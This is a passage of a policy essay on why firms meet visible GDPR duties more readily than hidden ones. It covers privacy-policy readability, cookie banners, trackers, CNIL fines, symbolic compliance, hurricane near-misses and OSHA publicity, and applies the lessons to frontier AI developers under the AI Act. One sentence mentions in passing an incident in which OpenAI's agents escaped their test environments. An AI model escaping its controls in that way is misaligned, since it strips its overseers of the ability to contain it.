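Readability changed little. It got about 4% worse on the Flesch score and 0.4% better on LIW. *Effective Regulation and Firm Compliance* (Gambato, Ganglmair and Krämer, 2026) repeats the comparison with 33 formulas. Readability fell on 22 of them and rose on seven.

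The readability rule has no pass mark, so nobody can say how many firms broke it. Gambato and colleagues instead compared the policies with pass marks from US insurance law. Texas requires insurance contracts to score at least 40 on the English Flesch test, and Massachusetts requires 50. After adjusting for the difference in language, they found that well under 30% of the German policies would meet the Texas standard and only a few percent would meet the Massachusetts one.

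#### Before and after the law

The GDPR very likely caused the increase in disclosure, because the averages jumped within the quarter in which it took effect. They did not jump in 2016, when the EU adopted it, so most firms seem to have waited until they had to act. The duty and the power to punish breaches began on the same day, so the timing doesn't show whether firms were responding to the duty or to enforcement. The EU's AI Act is a better test of this, because its duties for general-purpose models began a year before enforcement.

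The evidence on readability is weaker. Every German firm came under the GDPR at once, leaving no similar firms outside the law for comparison. The regressions also adjust for each calendar year's average, so the before-and-after estimate comes almost entirely from changes during 2018. It would pick up a sudden rewrite but not a slow improvement over the following years. LIW did improve more in later periods.

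Comparing two duties in the same document helps separate enforceability from salience. Any publicity about privacy in 2018 applied to both a firm's disclosure and the readability of its policy, so general concern about privacy can't easily explain why disclosure changed so much more than readability. Salience could explain the difference only if the publicity focused on missing information and ignored confusing language.

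Actual risk is harder to rule out because Ganglmair and colleagues didn't measure how much harm either breach does. A firm that believed hiding a use of personal data was worse than describing it badly would make the same choices as a firm that feared only inspectors. But a bad description could be the more harmful breach, since people can't protect themselves with information they don't understand. If hardly anyone reads privacy policies, as earlier research on online contracts suggests, neither breach may matter much to most customers.

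Another possible explanation is that clear writing costs firms more than disclosure. The model assumes that both cost the same, but a firm can meet the disclosure duty by adding paragraphs, while clear legal writing takes skill. Ganglmair and colleagues reply that if cost were the main cause, the firms that already wrote well should have improved most, because they can write clearly at lower cost. Instead, those firms' Flesch readability scores fell by about 10%, while the scores of firms with less readable policies rose by 2%. This doesn't rule out cost, because if most firms replaced their old policies with similar new ones, the most readable policies would get worse and the least readable would get better, whatever clear writing cost.

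#### Why policies became harder to read

The model predicted a small improvement in readability, so it cannot explain the fall in the Flesch score. One possible explanation, based on Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument, is that drafting long disclosures took time away from clear writing. But the extra content may have made the policies harder to read however much time firms spent on them. An EU advisory group acknowledged an "inherent tension" between giving people full details and keeping the text concise.

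Gambato and colleagues found that before the GDPR, privacy policies became easier to read as they went on. Afterwards, they still became easier through the first quarter, but then became harder in later parts, which contain more of the required disclosures, and somewhat easier again near the end. Firms may be taking more care over the opening because more people read it, which would be a small example of salience determining where effort goes within a document. An equally possible explanation is that the required disclosures are hard to write simply and firms happen to put them later.

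### Whether the formulas measure clarity

Readability formulas count syllables and words, so they don't measure whether a sentence is ambiguous, whether the important facts come first, or whether a customer would understand what a firm plans to do with her data. A firm that added headings and a summary table might help her without changing its policy's score.

Ganglmair and colleagues checked the formulas by having 14 people compare 700 pairs of short passages, which gave about 4,000 judgements of which passage was easier to read. LIW predicted those judgements best among the formulas they tried, so they used it. They added the Flesch score because US states already use it to regulate insurance contracts.

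Both formulas match human judgement only weakly. When the gap between two passages' Flesch scores grew by one standard deviation (a typical difference between policies), the share of judgements that agreed with the score rose by only 1.25 percentage points. For LIW, the rise was 2.85 points. So readers may not notice a 4% change in the Flesch score, and LIW, which matches human judgement better, shows a tiny improvement. The safest reading is that the GDPR did not make privacy policies noticeably clearer, but there is much less reason to think that it made them worse.

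A poor measure can still affect behaviour if firms expect regulators to use it. Gambato and colleagues consider the Flesch score an obvious choice for data regulators because of its history in insurance law. But a firm could raise its score by splitting sentences and shortening words without explaining anything better, and a study based on the score would count this symbolic compliance as success.

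### Scrutiny and regulators' budgets

A stronger test is whether policies were more readable where firms had more reason to fear an inspection. Ganglmair and colleagues had no direct data on how likely each firm thought an inspection was, so they used stand-ins. One was the number of cases per firm that Britain's data protection authority brought in each industry between 2012 and mid-2018. They assumed that German regulators would worry about the same industries.

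The Flesch score fell by 3.2% in the industries with the most British cases and by 4.5% in those with none. That fits the model, but industries with a medium number of cases had the largest fall, at 4.8%. If fear of inspection were driving the results, one would expect their fall to be between the other two.

The results for the other stand-ins are similar. Among firms in the information economy, the Flesch score fell less in industries where personal data was more important to the business. It also fell slightly less in industries that a few large firms dominate, though that result is statistically weak. Neither factor had a clear effect on LIW. Firms that depend on personal data may also have more customers who care about privacy, in which case they would write more clearly even without a regulator.

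Germany's federal system also allows a comparison of regulators' budgets. Sixteen state authorities enforce the same regulation on private firms, and each is normally responsible for the firms headquartered in its state. In 2018 their budgets ranged from about €5 to €44 per firm. Firms rarely choose their headquarters based on the data protection authority's budget, so comparing states is closer to an experiment than comparing industries.

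After the GDPR took effect, readability fell less where the authority had more money or staff, while disclosure did not clearly differ. Ganglmair and colleagues predicted this pattern, but it appears only in the Flesch score and is significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than researchers usually accept. The effect is also small, since going from the poorest authority to the richest would reduce the fall in readability by roughly 0.8 percentage points, out of about 4.

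Awkwardly, the same regression's separate term for the budget itself is negative and larger in size than the favourable effect after the GDPR (−0.0005 against +0.0002 per euro). Together, the two terms imply that increases in an authority's budget went with slightly less readable policies both before and after the law, though the relationship was weaker afterwards.

The results for individual states don't consistently match funding either. Gambato and colleagues report that authorities in the north and northeast generally had more money than those in the west and southwest. Yet readability fell most in Mecklenburg-Western Pomerania, in the northeast, and least in Rhineland-Palatinate, in the southwest. Berlin, with one of the best-funded authorities, had one of the smaller falls, but Bremen and Hamburg, also well funded, were nearer the middle.

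Even a strong budget effect would be hard to interpret. The model predicts that a richer regulator improves readability if clear writing is moderately costly for firms, but reduces it if the cost is high. Without knowing that cost, researchers could reconcile either result with the theory. The large difference between disclosure and readability is much better evidence for the enforceability explanation than the small differences among states.

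### From German firms to AI developers

About 62% of the firms in the sample have fewer than ten employees, and only 2% have 250 or more. A firm of five people probably has no in-house lawyer and may never have dealt with a data regulator. It could have neglected readability because nobody there thought about it, rather than because anyone calculated what an inspector could prove.

Large firms' Flesch scores fell by 0.5%, too little to distinguish from no change, compared with 4.1% for firms with fewer than ten employees. Large firms increased their weighted word counts about as much as small ones did. They may expect more attention from regulators, or they may have lawyers who can write clearly at little extra cost. Cloud computing companies are more similar to AI developers. *GDPR and the cloud* (Gao, Eller and Eggers, 2023) found that their privacy policies became no easier to read after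 the GDPR, and that many became significantly harder. So technical skill and legal staff don't seem to be enough to make companies meet the vaguer duty.

Frontier developers can expect much closer attention from regulators than an ordinary German firm. In 2018 the state authorities had about 0.1 to 0.7 staff for every 1,000 firms, whereas the European Commission has 38 AI officials to watch only a handful of frontier developers. A frontier developer is therefore closer to the case in the model where the regulator can inspect both duties.

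Ganglmair, Krämer and Gambato assume that an inspection finds a breach more than half the time, which is optimistic for duties such as securing model weights. Their threshold formula also works for lower probabilities when the regulator inspects both duties. With a 5% chance of detection and proof, regulation would lead a company to protect its weights only if doing so cost less than about 4.8% of v. The model also gives both duties the same cost, although good security costs far more than writing a safety framework.

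The size of the penalty also matters. In the model, a firm caught breaking a rule loses everything the policy was worth to it. The nearest equivalent for an AI developer is an order from the EU's AI Office to withdraw an AI model from the market. If an AI model were worth $10 billion to its developer, a 5% chance of losing it would justify spending up to about $476 million on each duty. How seriously a developer takes a duty that is hard to check may therefore depend on whether it believes the AI Office would ever order the withdrawal of a popular AI model.

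Employees could also change the calculation, because they can see things that an inspector would miss. If legal protection for whistleblowers raised the chance of exposing poor security from 5% to 30%, the threshold would rise from 4.8% to 23% of v, with the same fine and no new inspectors.

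## Other measurements of which GDPR duties firms met

Readers can see when a privacy policy is unclear, but breaches of some other GDPR duties can go unnoticed for years. These duties govern what a website's software does while a page loads, or how a firm handles a customer's data on its own computers. Researchers have measured how well firms meet several of them.

### Cookie banners

A cookie is a small file that a website stores on a visitor's device. Many cookies help advertisers follow people from one site to another, and EU law requires a site to get the visitor's consent before storing those. The site therefore has to show a notice, offer a real choice, and store no tracking cookies until the visitor agrees. Anyone who opens the page can see the notice and whether it has a reject button, but few visitors have the software needed to check whether the site stores tracking cookies before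 they agree.

Cookie notices spread much faster than the option to accept or reject cookies. *(Un)informed Consent* (2019) found notices on 62.1% of 6,579 popular European sites after the GDPR took effect, up from 46.1% in January 2018. *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* (Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues, 2026) replayed archived copies of 11,364 sites from 30 European countries. Of the 2,479 sites that had a banner throughout the study period, only 2.94% offered both an accept and a reject option in September 2018, and 30.66% did six years later.

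Their software detected only about half of the banners they found by hand, and it misses some banners that have no reject button. The trend is more reliable than the levels, although the share of banners from known suppliers that the software missed also rose, from 41% to 50%.

Even when a site lets visitors reject cookies, the rejection may not work. France's data protection authority, CNIL, fined the publisher Condé Nast €750,000 after inspectors found that vanityfair.fr stored cookies as soon as visitors arrived. The site's refusal tools failed to stop them, according to Digital Watch's *Vanity Fair publisher penalised for cookie breaches*.

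A firm that cared only about harm would have dealt with its cookies first, because a banner that doesn't control them protects nobody. The order in which firms acted is therefore evidence against actual risk as the explanation. It doesn't show whether enforceability or salience explains their choices, since customers and inspectors see the same banner. Cost also matters, because a notice is inexpensive, while a working reject button reduces a site's advertising income.

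### Outside vendors on websites

Websites rely on outside vendors to sell advertising space, count visitors and host videos, and these vendors may receive personal data whenever a page loads. The GDPR requires firms to limit the personal data they process, but it sets no maximum number of vendors.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, scanned the home pages of more than 27,000 popular sites 14 times between May and December 2018, using a connection that appeared to be in France. The average site had 14.5 vendors just before the law took effect and 12.4 a week later, a fall of about 15%. Three-quarters of the fall came within about two days of the deadline. By December the average had returned to its level before the law. The number of advertising vendors, which regulators criticized most, fell by 24% at first and was still 6% below its old level at the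 end of the year.

The scans never clicked on a banner, so they counted vendors that loaded without consent. Among sites that used a consent tool, the share that loaded no vendors did not rise after the deadline. Many sites were already sharing data when they asked for permission.

Regulators did not fine any website over cookies under the new rules until the end of 2020. Johnson and colleagues suggest that sites may have felt less pressure when no penalties came, which fits the enforceability explanation. But vendor use had been growing by about 6% a year before the law, and continued growth could account for about a fifth of the rebound. Most of the increase came from vendors the sites hadn't used before, and only a third of the links that sites cut in the first week had returned by December.

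Over the same months, Google searches about the GDPR peaked around the deadline and then fell quickly during the summer. Johnson and colleagues use these searches as a rough measure of salience and find that sites used fewer vendors when searches were high. Their regression controls for a steady trend after the deadline but not for other changes from week to week. Anything else that faded after May 2018, including fear of a fine, could therefore look like an effect of salience.

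They also compared sites by how strict their national regulator was, using a 2008 survey of 4,835 organizations that handle personal data. Sites under stricter regulators cut fewer vendors at first and added fewer back. The differences were modest, and in the full regression strictness alone had no clear effect on either the fall or the recovery. But the link between searches and vendor use was weaker by almost half where the regulator was one standard deviation stricter than average. One possible reason is that lax regulators act mainly when the public is paying attention, while strict ones act steadily. If so, salience affects firms partly by changing the chance of enforcement.

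Sites with a small European audience cut about twice as many vendors as sites whose visitors were mostly European, and this difference is more useful for separating the explanations. Enforceability could explain it, because GDPR fines can reach 4% of a firm's worldwide revenue. A site with a 5% European audience was risking a fine based on all its revenue to protect the advertising income from that 5%. Actual risk doesn't explain the difference, since a European visitor loses as much privacy on either kind of site. Salience predicts the opposite, because firms that served mainly Europeans probably heard more about the law.

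Johnson and colleagues had no comparison group, which makes a lasting effect harder to establish. Miller, Lukic and Skiera (2024), in *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking*, followed 294 publishers for 32 months and compared those in the EU with those outside it. The average number of trackers rose from 16.6 to 22.8 for EU publishers and from 9.3 to 19.4 for the others. If EU publishers had added as many as the others, they would have averaged 26.7, so the law's estimated effect is about four fewer trackers per publisher, or 15%.

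Trackers that collect and share identifying data accounted for 2.2 of the four-tracker reduction. These trackers are the most invasive, so the result is consistent with firms responding to actual risk, but the law also targets them. The estimate depends heavily on a comparison group whose tracker use doubled from a much lower starting point. In a larger sample of 29,735 publishers, Miller and colleagues found a reduction of only about one tracker.

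### Requests for personal data

The GDPR also gives people the right to a copy of the data a firm holds about them. Only the person who asks sees the reply, and she rarely knows enough to tell whether it is complete.

For *How do App Vendors Respond to Subject Access Requests?*, Kröger, Lindemann and Herrmann (2020) sent subject access requests to the makers of 225 mobile apps popular in Germany, in three rounds between 2015 and 2019. Depending on the round, 19% to 26% of the companies were unreachable or didn't reply, and 15% to 53% fulfilled the request. The success rate fell between the start of GDPR enforcement and the last round. This resembles the rebound in vendor use, but two rounds are too few to establish a trend.

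Pavur and Knerr (2019), in *GDPArrrrr*, tested whether firms would give personal data to the wrong person. With his fiancée's permission, Pavur wrote to about 150 organizations in her name, asking for her data. Of the 83 that held data about her, roughly a quarter handed it over without properly checking who was asking. A firm that ranked its duties by harm would worry more about giving data to an impostor than about replying late. Either fear of missing the legal deadline or ignorance could explain the mistake.

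### France's cookie campaign

CNIL published new cookie guidelines in October 2020 and gave websites six months to follow them. It then carried out 125 online checks and issued 94 orders to comply, according to CNIL's *Evolution of practices on the Web regarding cookies* (2023). It also fined some large companies without a warning. From 2020 to 2022 it imposed eight cookie sanctions totalling €421 million, of which Google paid €250 million.

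Most firms that received an order obeyed it. In the second wave, about 40 organizations received orders, and 30 had complied by the time CNIL's *Refusing cookies should be as easy as accepting them* (2021) came out that autumn. Four more had asked for extra time.

To measure the wider effect, CNIL scanned the 1,000 most popular websites in France and counted the third-party cookies stored before the visitor made any choice. Third-party cookies come from companies other than the site itself.

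| | January 2021 | August 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Sites storing more than six third-party cookies | 24% | 12% |
| Sites storing none | 20% | 29% |

CNIL was evaluating its own campaign without a comparison country. Browser makers were restricting third-party cookies in the same period, so some of the fall might have happened anyway. Sites could also have switched to forms of tracking that the scan didn't count. CNIL cautions that it measured cookies, not compliance with the law.

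Johnson and colleagues found that vendor use fell around the end of CNIL's grace period in spring 2021. Dimova and colleagues, one of whom works at CNIL, found no jump in reject buttons then, but did find one after 31 December 2021, when CNIL ruled against Google and Facebook for making cookies harder to refuse than to accept. They report that 16% more French sites had a reject option by March 2022, and a further 22% by September. Those percentages come from only 81 sites.

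The ruling both showed that CNIL would punish this breach and settled much of the argument about what a lawful banner looked like. *Using Salient Object Detection to Identify Manipulative Cookie Banners that Circumvent GDPR* (2025) finds that most sites comply quickly once a ruling condemns a particular design. It also found cookie paywalls, which make visitors either pay or accept tracking, on 6.3% of EU sites. The first study of paywalls had found them on 0.7%. Some firms apparently obeyed the clear rule and moved to a design whose legality was harder to judge.

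CNIL could act quickly because the cookie rules come from an older EU directive, which any national regulator can enforce on its own territory. Under the GDPR, the regulator in the country where a company is based normally leads a cross-border case, and most large technology companies are based in Ireland for this purpose. Newman (2026), in *EU privacy rules spur platforms’ behavior changes on cookies, CNIL official says*, reports that a proposed EU law would in many cases remove national regulators' power to enforce the cookie rules themselves. If it passes, researchers could check whether large companies' banners get worse in France once CNIL can no longer fine them directly.

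### Whether a fine on one firm changes others

National authorities imposed a fine in only 1.3% of their cases between 2018 and 2023, according to noyb's *Data Protection Day* (2025). noyb is an Austrian group that campaigns for stricter enforcement, but it took the data from official statistics. The figure covers investigations that regulators opened themselves as well as complaints. For complaints alone, noyb gives the example of Spain, which received 15,128 in 2022 and issued 378 fines, or 2.5%. Some complaints are unfounded, and others end when the firm fixes the problem, so these percentages understate the chance that a real breach has consequences.

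The newest totals show that GDPR fines vary widely in size between countries. Authorities issued 2,161 fines worth €1.145 billion in 2025 (GRC Report's *GDPR Enforcement Tops €1.1 Billion in 2025*). Ireland issued four fines totalling nearly €531 million, almost all of it from TikTok, while Slovakia issued 542 totalling €468,953 (Hayes Solicitors' *EDPB 2025 Report Signals Shift Toward Simpler GDPR Compliance*). The average Slovak fine was therefore about €865.

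If frequent fines made other firms comply, countries that fine more often should have better cookie banners. The table combines noyb's fine rates for the countries that fine most and least often with Dimova and colleagues' figures on cookies. It leaves out Cyprus, where they found too few banners to report.

| Country | Data protection cases ending in a fine, 2018–2023 | Cookie cases found | Banners with a reject option, September 2024 |
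|---|---|---|---|
| Slovakia | 6.84% | 0 | 42.7% |
| Bulgaria | 4.19% | 0 | 14.1% |
| Greece | 2.65% | 4 | 20.7% |
| Croatia | 2.54% | 5 | 27.7% |
| Ireland | 0.26% | 4 | 40.4% |
| Sweden | 0.25% | 9 | 26.6% |
| Finland | 0.21% | 5 | 44.2% |
| Poland | 0.18% | 2 | 20.3% |
| France | 0.10% | 43 | 42.0% |
| Netherlands | 0.03% | 14 | 25.8% |

The four countries that fine most often average 26%, lower than the 33% average for the other six. Ten countries are too few to prove much, and the fine rates cover every kind of data protection case. But France shows how a regulator can fine a tiny share of cases and still be feared, because it fines famous companies heavily and sends orders to many others. The French regulator, CNIL, issued 143 compliance orders and 83 sanctions in 2025, according to its *Sanctions and corrective measures* (2026).

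Across 23 countries, Dimova and colleagues found a correlation of 0.42 between the share of banners with a reject option and the number of cookie cases. The correlation with whether the regulator had published guidance on banners was stronger, at 0.62. Denmark had the highest share, at 60.6%, and they found no cookie fines there. Guidance may matter more than punishment for a duty that firms find confusing. It is also possible that countries where people care more about privacy have both more active regulators and more careful firms.

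Studies of single fines are less conclusive. Miller (2025), in *Did EU Data Laws Really Rein in Online Tracking?*, says that websites used fewer trackers after CNIL fined Google €50 million in January 2019, but that tracking later rebounded. A temporary response is consistent with firms reacting to salience, though they may also have concluded that regulators would not pursue them. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* (2024) examined web traffic around the same fine and warns that studying one event can't isolate the effect of more salient enforcement. CNIL fined Google again in September 2025, this time €325 million, in its third large cookie fine against the company.

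A campaign by noyb isolates the effect of detection better, because it raised the chance of getting caught without changing the law or the size of the fines. In May 2021 the group sent complaints about some 500 websites that used banners from OneTrust, a company that sells consent software. Dimova and colleagues report that 42% of the sites had fixed the problems by August. Those sites knew that noyb had already found their breaches, so the result is little evidence of how firms that only heard about the campaign responded.

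### Symbolic compliance

In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), the sociologist Lauren Edelman explained why firms might build visible structures that change little. Edelman studied how US employers responded to civil rights law, which banned discrimination without specifying what an employer had to do. Many employers created special offices and wrote anti-discrimination rules, which let them show respect for the law while leaving managers much of their freedom to carry on as before. Edelman expected this response where a law is vague, regulates procedures more than results, and is weakly enforced. In later work, Edelman and colleagues found that judges increasingly treated such structures as evidence of compliance, so employers had helped decide what the law meant.

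The legal scholar Ari Waldman argues in *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020) that the same thing is happening to privacy. Companies produce policies, assessments and records, often with software from outside suppliers, and the paperwork comes to be treated as privacy itself. Consent software partly fits this description. Dimova and colleagues found it on 11.6% of sites in 2018 and 40.3% in 2024. Only about half of the banners from the two largest suppliers had a reject option, though that was higher than the 26.7% for sites without such software.

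This differs from the enforceability explanation because nobody has to calculate a fine. A manager may believe that a privacy office or a banner is what the law requires. Tougher penalties would then produce more offices and banners unless the regulator also checked what they achieved.

Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan are more hopeful. For *Privacy on the Ground* (2015), they interviewed leading privacy officers in five countries and found that companies in the United States and Germany had built privacy most deeply into business decisions. Broad duties and outside pressure in those countries let privacy officers influence product design. A privacy office that starts as a symbolic gesture can gain staff, expertise and allies. But Bamberger and Mulligan chose officers with a reputation for good work, so their interviews don't show how such offices usually develop.

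Both views predict that empty banners come first, but they differ on what follows. The tenfold rise in reject options over six years supports Bamberger and Mulligan's view. The timing supports it less, because the first surge came in 2022, after noyb's complaints and CNIL's fines. A second surge in 2024 has no obvious single cause, so it is more plausible in that case that firms had learned to comply properly.

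### From websites to frontier developers

The GDPR applies to millions of firms, so a small website can neglect its duties and hope to go unnoticed. Frontier AI developers are few and closely watched, so this kind of neglect should be rarer among them.

The gap between visible and hidden duties inside one company is more likely to carry over to AI companies. CNIL checked 1,000 sites with a program, and the AI Office could check for missing training-data summaries just as easily, but it can't check the security of model weights this way. A duty to allocate resources "appropriate" to a model's risks is also closer to the vague duties that Edelman studied than to a rule about a reject button, so a developer could comply in form by appointing a committee.

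A fine on one frontier developer would affect the others sooner than a cookie fine affects small publishers, because the developers' lawyers will read the whole decision. It could also settle what a vague duty means, as the ruling against Google and Facebook did. But the first cookie fines on websites came two and a half years after the GDPR took effect, and the same delay would put the first AI Act fine in early 2029. If developers behave as websites did in 2018, any effort they add for the August 2026 deadline will decline before any fine arrives, starting with work that outsiders can't see.

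Last-minute compliance is also less useful for AI. A website can add a button for rejecting cookies in an afternoon, and each day of delay harms each visitor only slightly. Securing a company's networks against a well-funded thief takes much longer, and if a developer waits for the first fine, its model weights may already have been stolen.

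## Statistical studies of how firms respond to vivid events and bad press

Public interest in the GDPR and fear of its fines may have faded together in 2018, so it is hard to tell which one websites were responding to. A hurricane that strikes a nearby county provides a cleaner test, because managers can't ignore it but it changes neither the law nor the danger to their own firms.

### Hurricanes that missed

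Dessaint and Matray (2017), in *Do managers overreact to salient risks?*, examined 15 hurricanes that hit the US mainland between 1989 and 2008, each causing more than $5 billion of damage. For every county with losses, they picked the five nearest counties without any. They compared firms headquartered in those neighbouring counties, which had a near miss, with firms farther away. The full sample has 11,948 companies.

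The researchers could not observe how likely managers thought a hurricane was, so they looked at how much cash firms held. A hurricane can wreck a firm's buildings and cut its sales, insurance rarely covers all the losses, and many firms keep cash for such emergencies. Managers who become more afraid of hurricanes should therefore hold more cash.

Dessaint and Matray subtracted the change in cash at distant firms from the change at neighbouring firms, which removes the effect of shocks common to every firm, such as a recession. The extra cash peaked at about 1.1% of total assets, or $15 million for an average-sized firm, and disappeared within two years.

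| Quarters after the hurricane | Extra cash at neighbouring firms, as a percentage of assets |
|---|---|
| −1 | 0.40 (not distinguishable from zero) |
| 0 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 1.16 |
| 3 | 1.06 |
| 4 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 0.70 |
| 6 | 0.42 |
| 7 | 0.34 (not distinguishable from zero) |
| 8 | 0.29 (not distinguishable from zero) |

There was already a small gap in the quarter before the hurricane. It may be noise, but if it is real, the increase caused by the near miss is closer to 0.8 points than to 1.1.

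Company filings support the idea that fear led neighbouring firms to hold more cash. The share of these firms that mentioned hurricanes as a risk rose from about 1.3% to 2.1% in the quarter when their cash holdings peaked, then fell back. Firms that mentioned the risk added about three times as much cash as those that didn't.

#### Why the risk had not changed

About two hurricanes a year have struck the US mainland since 1850, with no upward or downward trend. Dessaint and Matray also found that a near miss didn't make a county more likely to be hit over the next two years. A manager who knew the odds before the hurricane therefore had no reason to revise them afterwards.

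A near miss may have taught some managers about a risk they had misjudged, but their new estimates should then have fallen slowly. Dessaint and Matray give the example of a manager who puts the yearly risk at 6%, give or take 3 points. A hurricane would raise that estimate to about 7.5%, and a year without one would lower it only to 7.41%. Undoing half of the increase would take more than eight years without a hurricane, yet the extra cash was gone after 21 months.

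The hurricane doesn't seem to have raised the neighbouring firms' cash holdings by affecting their business, for example by making them save up to rebuild the disaster area or worry about customers there. Their sales and investment didn't change noticeably, and their share prices barely moved when the hurricane struck. Cash also rose at 614 firms that were vulnerable to hurricanes but were, on average, 444 miles from the damage. Dessaint and Matray found the same temporary rise at US firms in earthquake zones after 11 major earthquakes in other countries. An earthquake abroad can hardly disrupt a Californian firm's local customers, and they argue that it provides no information about the risk in California.

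Firms responded less as near misses repeated. After adjusting for firm age, they raised their cash holdings by about 2.1 percentage points after the first near miss and 1.9 after the second. The estimate for the third onwards is almost zero and imprecise, but its difference from the first is statistically significant. If the storms had been damaging nearby firms' business, the third near miss should have had as much effect as the first.

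#### How large the mistake was

A firm hit by a hurricane lost about $14 million in market value, and the chance of being hit was 6% to 9%, depending on which hurricanes are counted. The expected loss was therefore only $0.8 million to $1.3 million. Dessaint and Matray compare this with the $15 million in extra cash and conclude that managers greatly overestimated the danger.

That comparison exaggerates the mistake, because a firm that sets cash aside still has it. Neighbouring firms held an average of $11 million in extra cash over the first year. They earned 0.4% on their cash when government bills paid 4.1%, so holding the extra cost them about $400,000 a year, which is less than the expected loss. Investors' reactions are better evidence of waste. An extra dollar of cash normally raised a firm's market value by 72 cents, but after a near miss it added 29 cents less at neighbouring firms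 than at distant ones. That is a loss of about $3.2 million on $11 million.

Large firms reacted less, which Dessaint and Matray attribute to easier access to credit, less dependence on one local market, and more decisions made by committee. Frontier developers are large, and many have committees for safety decisions, so they may also react less than the average firm in this sample.

Unlike a distant hurricane, an AI incident usually gives companies information about their own risks, as the escape of OpenAI's agents did for competitors with similar test environments. A rise in safety effort after such an incident is therefore weak evidence of overreaction. A return to the old level within two years would be stronger evidence, unless the company had fixed the problem in the meantime.

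Vivid events can also influence companies through their investors. Fich and Xu (2025), in *Do salient climatic risks affect shareholder voting?*, studied 357,649 votes by institutional investors on environmental proposals at US companies. Mutual funds in areas that a hurricane had just hit were more likely to back such proposals, even at companies that the hurricane hadn't touched. Share prices responded less favourably when proposals passed with those funds' support, which Fich and Xu interpret as a sign of overreaction. But they did not measure the benefit to the public, which a policy can provide even if it costs shareholders money. Share prices would be a similarly incomplete measure of AI safety policies, because most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on people who own no shares in the company.

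### Bad press and social media rules

Bad press usually concerns a danger to other people, whereas a hurricane makes managers think about a danger to their own firm. A group of political scientists and media researchers tested whether bad press changes the written rules of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. They collected 19,560 articles about the three platforms that 26 American and British news outlets published between 2005 and the start of 2021. Their software classified about a third of the articles as negative, and it agreed with human judgement about 80% of the time. They compared this coverage with 252 changes, half of them Facebook's, to the platforms' terms of service, privacy policies and community guidelines.

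The results are hazard ratios. The hazard here is the rate at which platforms change their rules at a given moment, among those that haven't yet done so. A hazard ratio compares two such rates, and a ratio of 1 means that a factor makes no difference. For negative coverage accumulated since the last rule change, the ratio was 1.06, so each extra unit went with a 6% higher rate. If a platform had a 10% chance of changing its rules in a given week, one more unit would raise that to about 10.6%. The effects multiply, so 12 extra units would roughly double the rate.

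The association was strongest in the first three months after a platform's previous rule change and lasted for about 32 weeks. After that it seems to have reversed, though the later estimates are much less certain. Bad press may therefore do more to speed up a second revision than to prompt one at a company that has not changed its rules for a year.

Coverage that wasn't negative was associated with slightly fewer changes (a ratio of 0.97). This is similar to Hoffman and Ocasio's finding that blame mattered more than the amount of coverage. Criticism of a platform's policies had no more effect than criticism of anything else it did. The platforms' profits made no clear difference.

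Coverage of regulatory action had a ratio of 0.87, so each extra unit went with a 13% lower rate of rule changes. If platforms rewrite their rules because they fear regulators, we would expect the opposite. A company under investigation may prefer to wait until it knows what the regulator wants, or its lawyers may worry that new rules would look like an admission. The measure is also a poor test of enforceability because it counts news articles, not the chance or size of a penalty. Many articles about regulatory action are also critical. If both measures count single articles, a critical article about regulatory action would multiply the rate by 1.06 × 0.87, or about 0.92, making a change slightly less likely.

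A bigger limitation is that the researchers didn't record what changed. A new privacy policy might ban a harmful practice, permit one, or protect the company from lawsuits. They also didn't check whether the platforms enforced their new rules or whether users came to less harm. Rewriting a document is one of the easiest responses to criticism, and an AI company could revise its safety framework after a scandal without changing how it tests its models.

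The researchers also warn that their method can't establish cause. A data leak could produce both angry articles and a new privacy policy, even if nobody at the company read the articles.

### Press releases about unsafe workplaces

Stronger evidence that publicity can reduce harm comes from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US regulator of workplace safety. OSHA and its state counterparts inspect fewer than 1% of workplaces a year. In 2009 OSHA told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to a fine above $40,000 in most regions or $45,000 in the rest. In *Regulation by Shaming*, Matthew Johnson (2020) used these cutoffs to measure how publicity affected other employers.

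A workplace with a $41,000 fine is probably much like one with a $39,000 fine, but OSHA was more likely to publicize the first. OSHA never announced the cutoff, so employers couldn't try to stay just under it. If the neighbours of workplaces fined just above the cutoff behave differently from the neighbours of those fined just below it, the press releases are probably the cause.

Regional offices didn't follow the rule strictly, so crossing the cutoff didn't always lead to a press release. In Johnson's 2017 draft, which gives the method in full, crossing it raised the chance of one by 26 percentage points and led to 0.45 fewer violations per inspection at other workplaces in the same sector within 5 kilometres. Dividing 0.45 by 0.26 gives the effect of an actual press release, about 1.7 fewer violations per inspection. This is a 73% fall from the average of 2.36 at comparable workplaces.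 The improvement lasted at least three years, compared with 21 months in the hurricane study.

Serious accidents fell too. Over three years, groups of workplaces near a facility with a fine just above the cutoff had 47% fewer inspections triggered by a death or by the hospitalization of three or more workers. The estimate is imprecise because such accidents are rare, but unlike the cash and platform studies, it measures harm directly.

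Johnson's best-known result is that one press release deters as many violations as 210 inspections. Safety+Health's *‘Regulation by Shaming’* explains the calculation. In the three years after a press release, OSHA carries out about 311 inspections in the same industry within 31 miles and finds about 30% fewer violations. An ordinary inspection reduces later violations at the same workplace by 48%. Multiplying 311 by 0.30 and dividing by 0.48 gives 194, which is close to the published figure given the rounding. The 2017 draft counted only workplaces within 5 kilometres and estimated the equivalent at 40 or more inspections. The figure therefore depends heavily on how far the effect is assumed to reach, although even 40 inspections would cost far more than a press release.

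#### Why the employers improved

Employers may have improved because the press releases made them expect an inspection. Johnson tested one version of this explanation, that managers treated a press release as a guide to what OSHA would look for next. They would then have concentrated on the hazards it named, but violations of other rules fell at least as much. The publicized workplaces also seem to have improved more than workplaces with nearly the same fine and no publicity, though this comparison covers few workplaces. Managers at the publicized workplaces already knew that OSHA inspects and fines, so the extra improvement probably had a cause other than expecting an inspection.

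Johnson favors the explanation that employers feared pressure from their workers. Compliance improved only in areas with strong unions, where workers who read about a dangerous plant nearby could demand changes at their own. On this account, publicity not only reminds employers about safety but also gives people who can hurt the company a reason to do so.

Enforceability could also help explain the union result. Employees' complaints can trigger OSHA inspections, and workers backed by a union may be more willing to complain. Strong unions could therefore raise the chance that OSHA detects violations as well as the damage from bad publicity.

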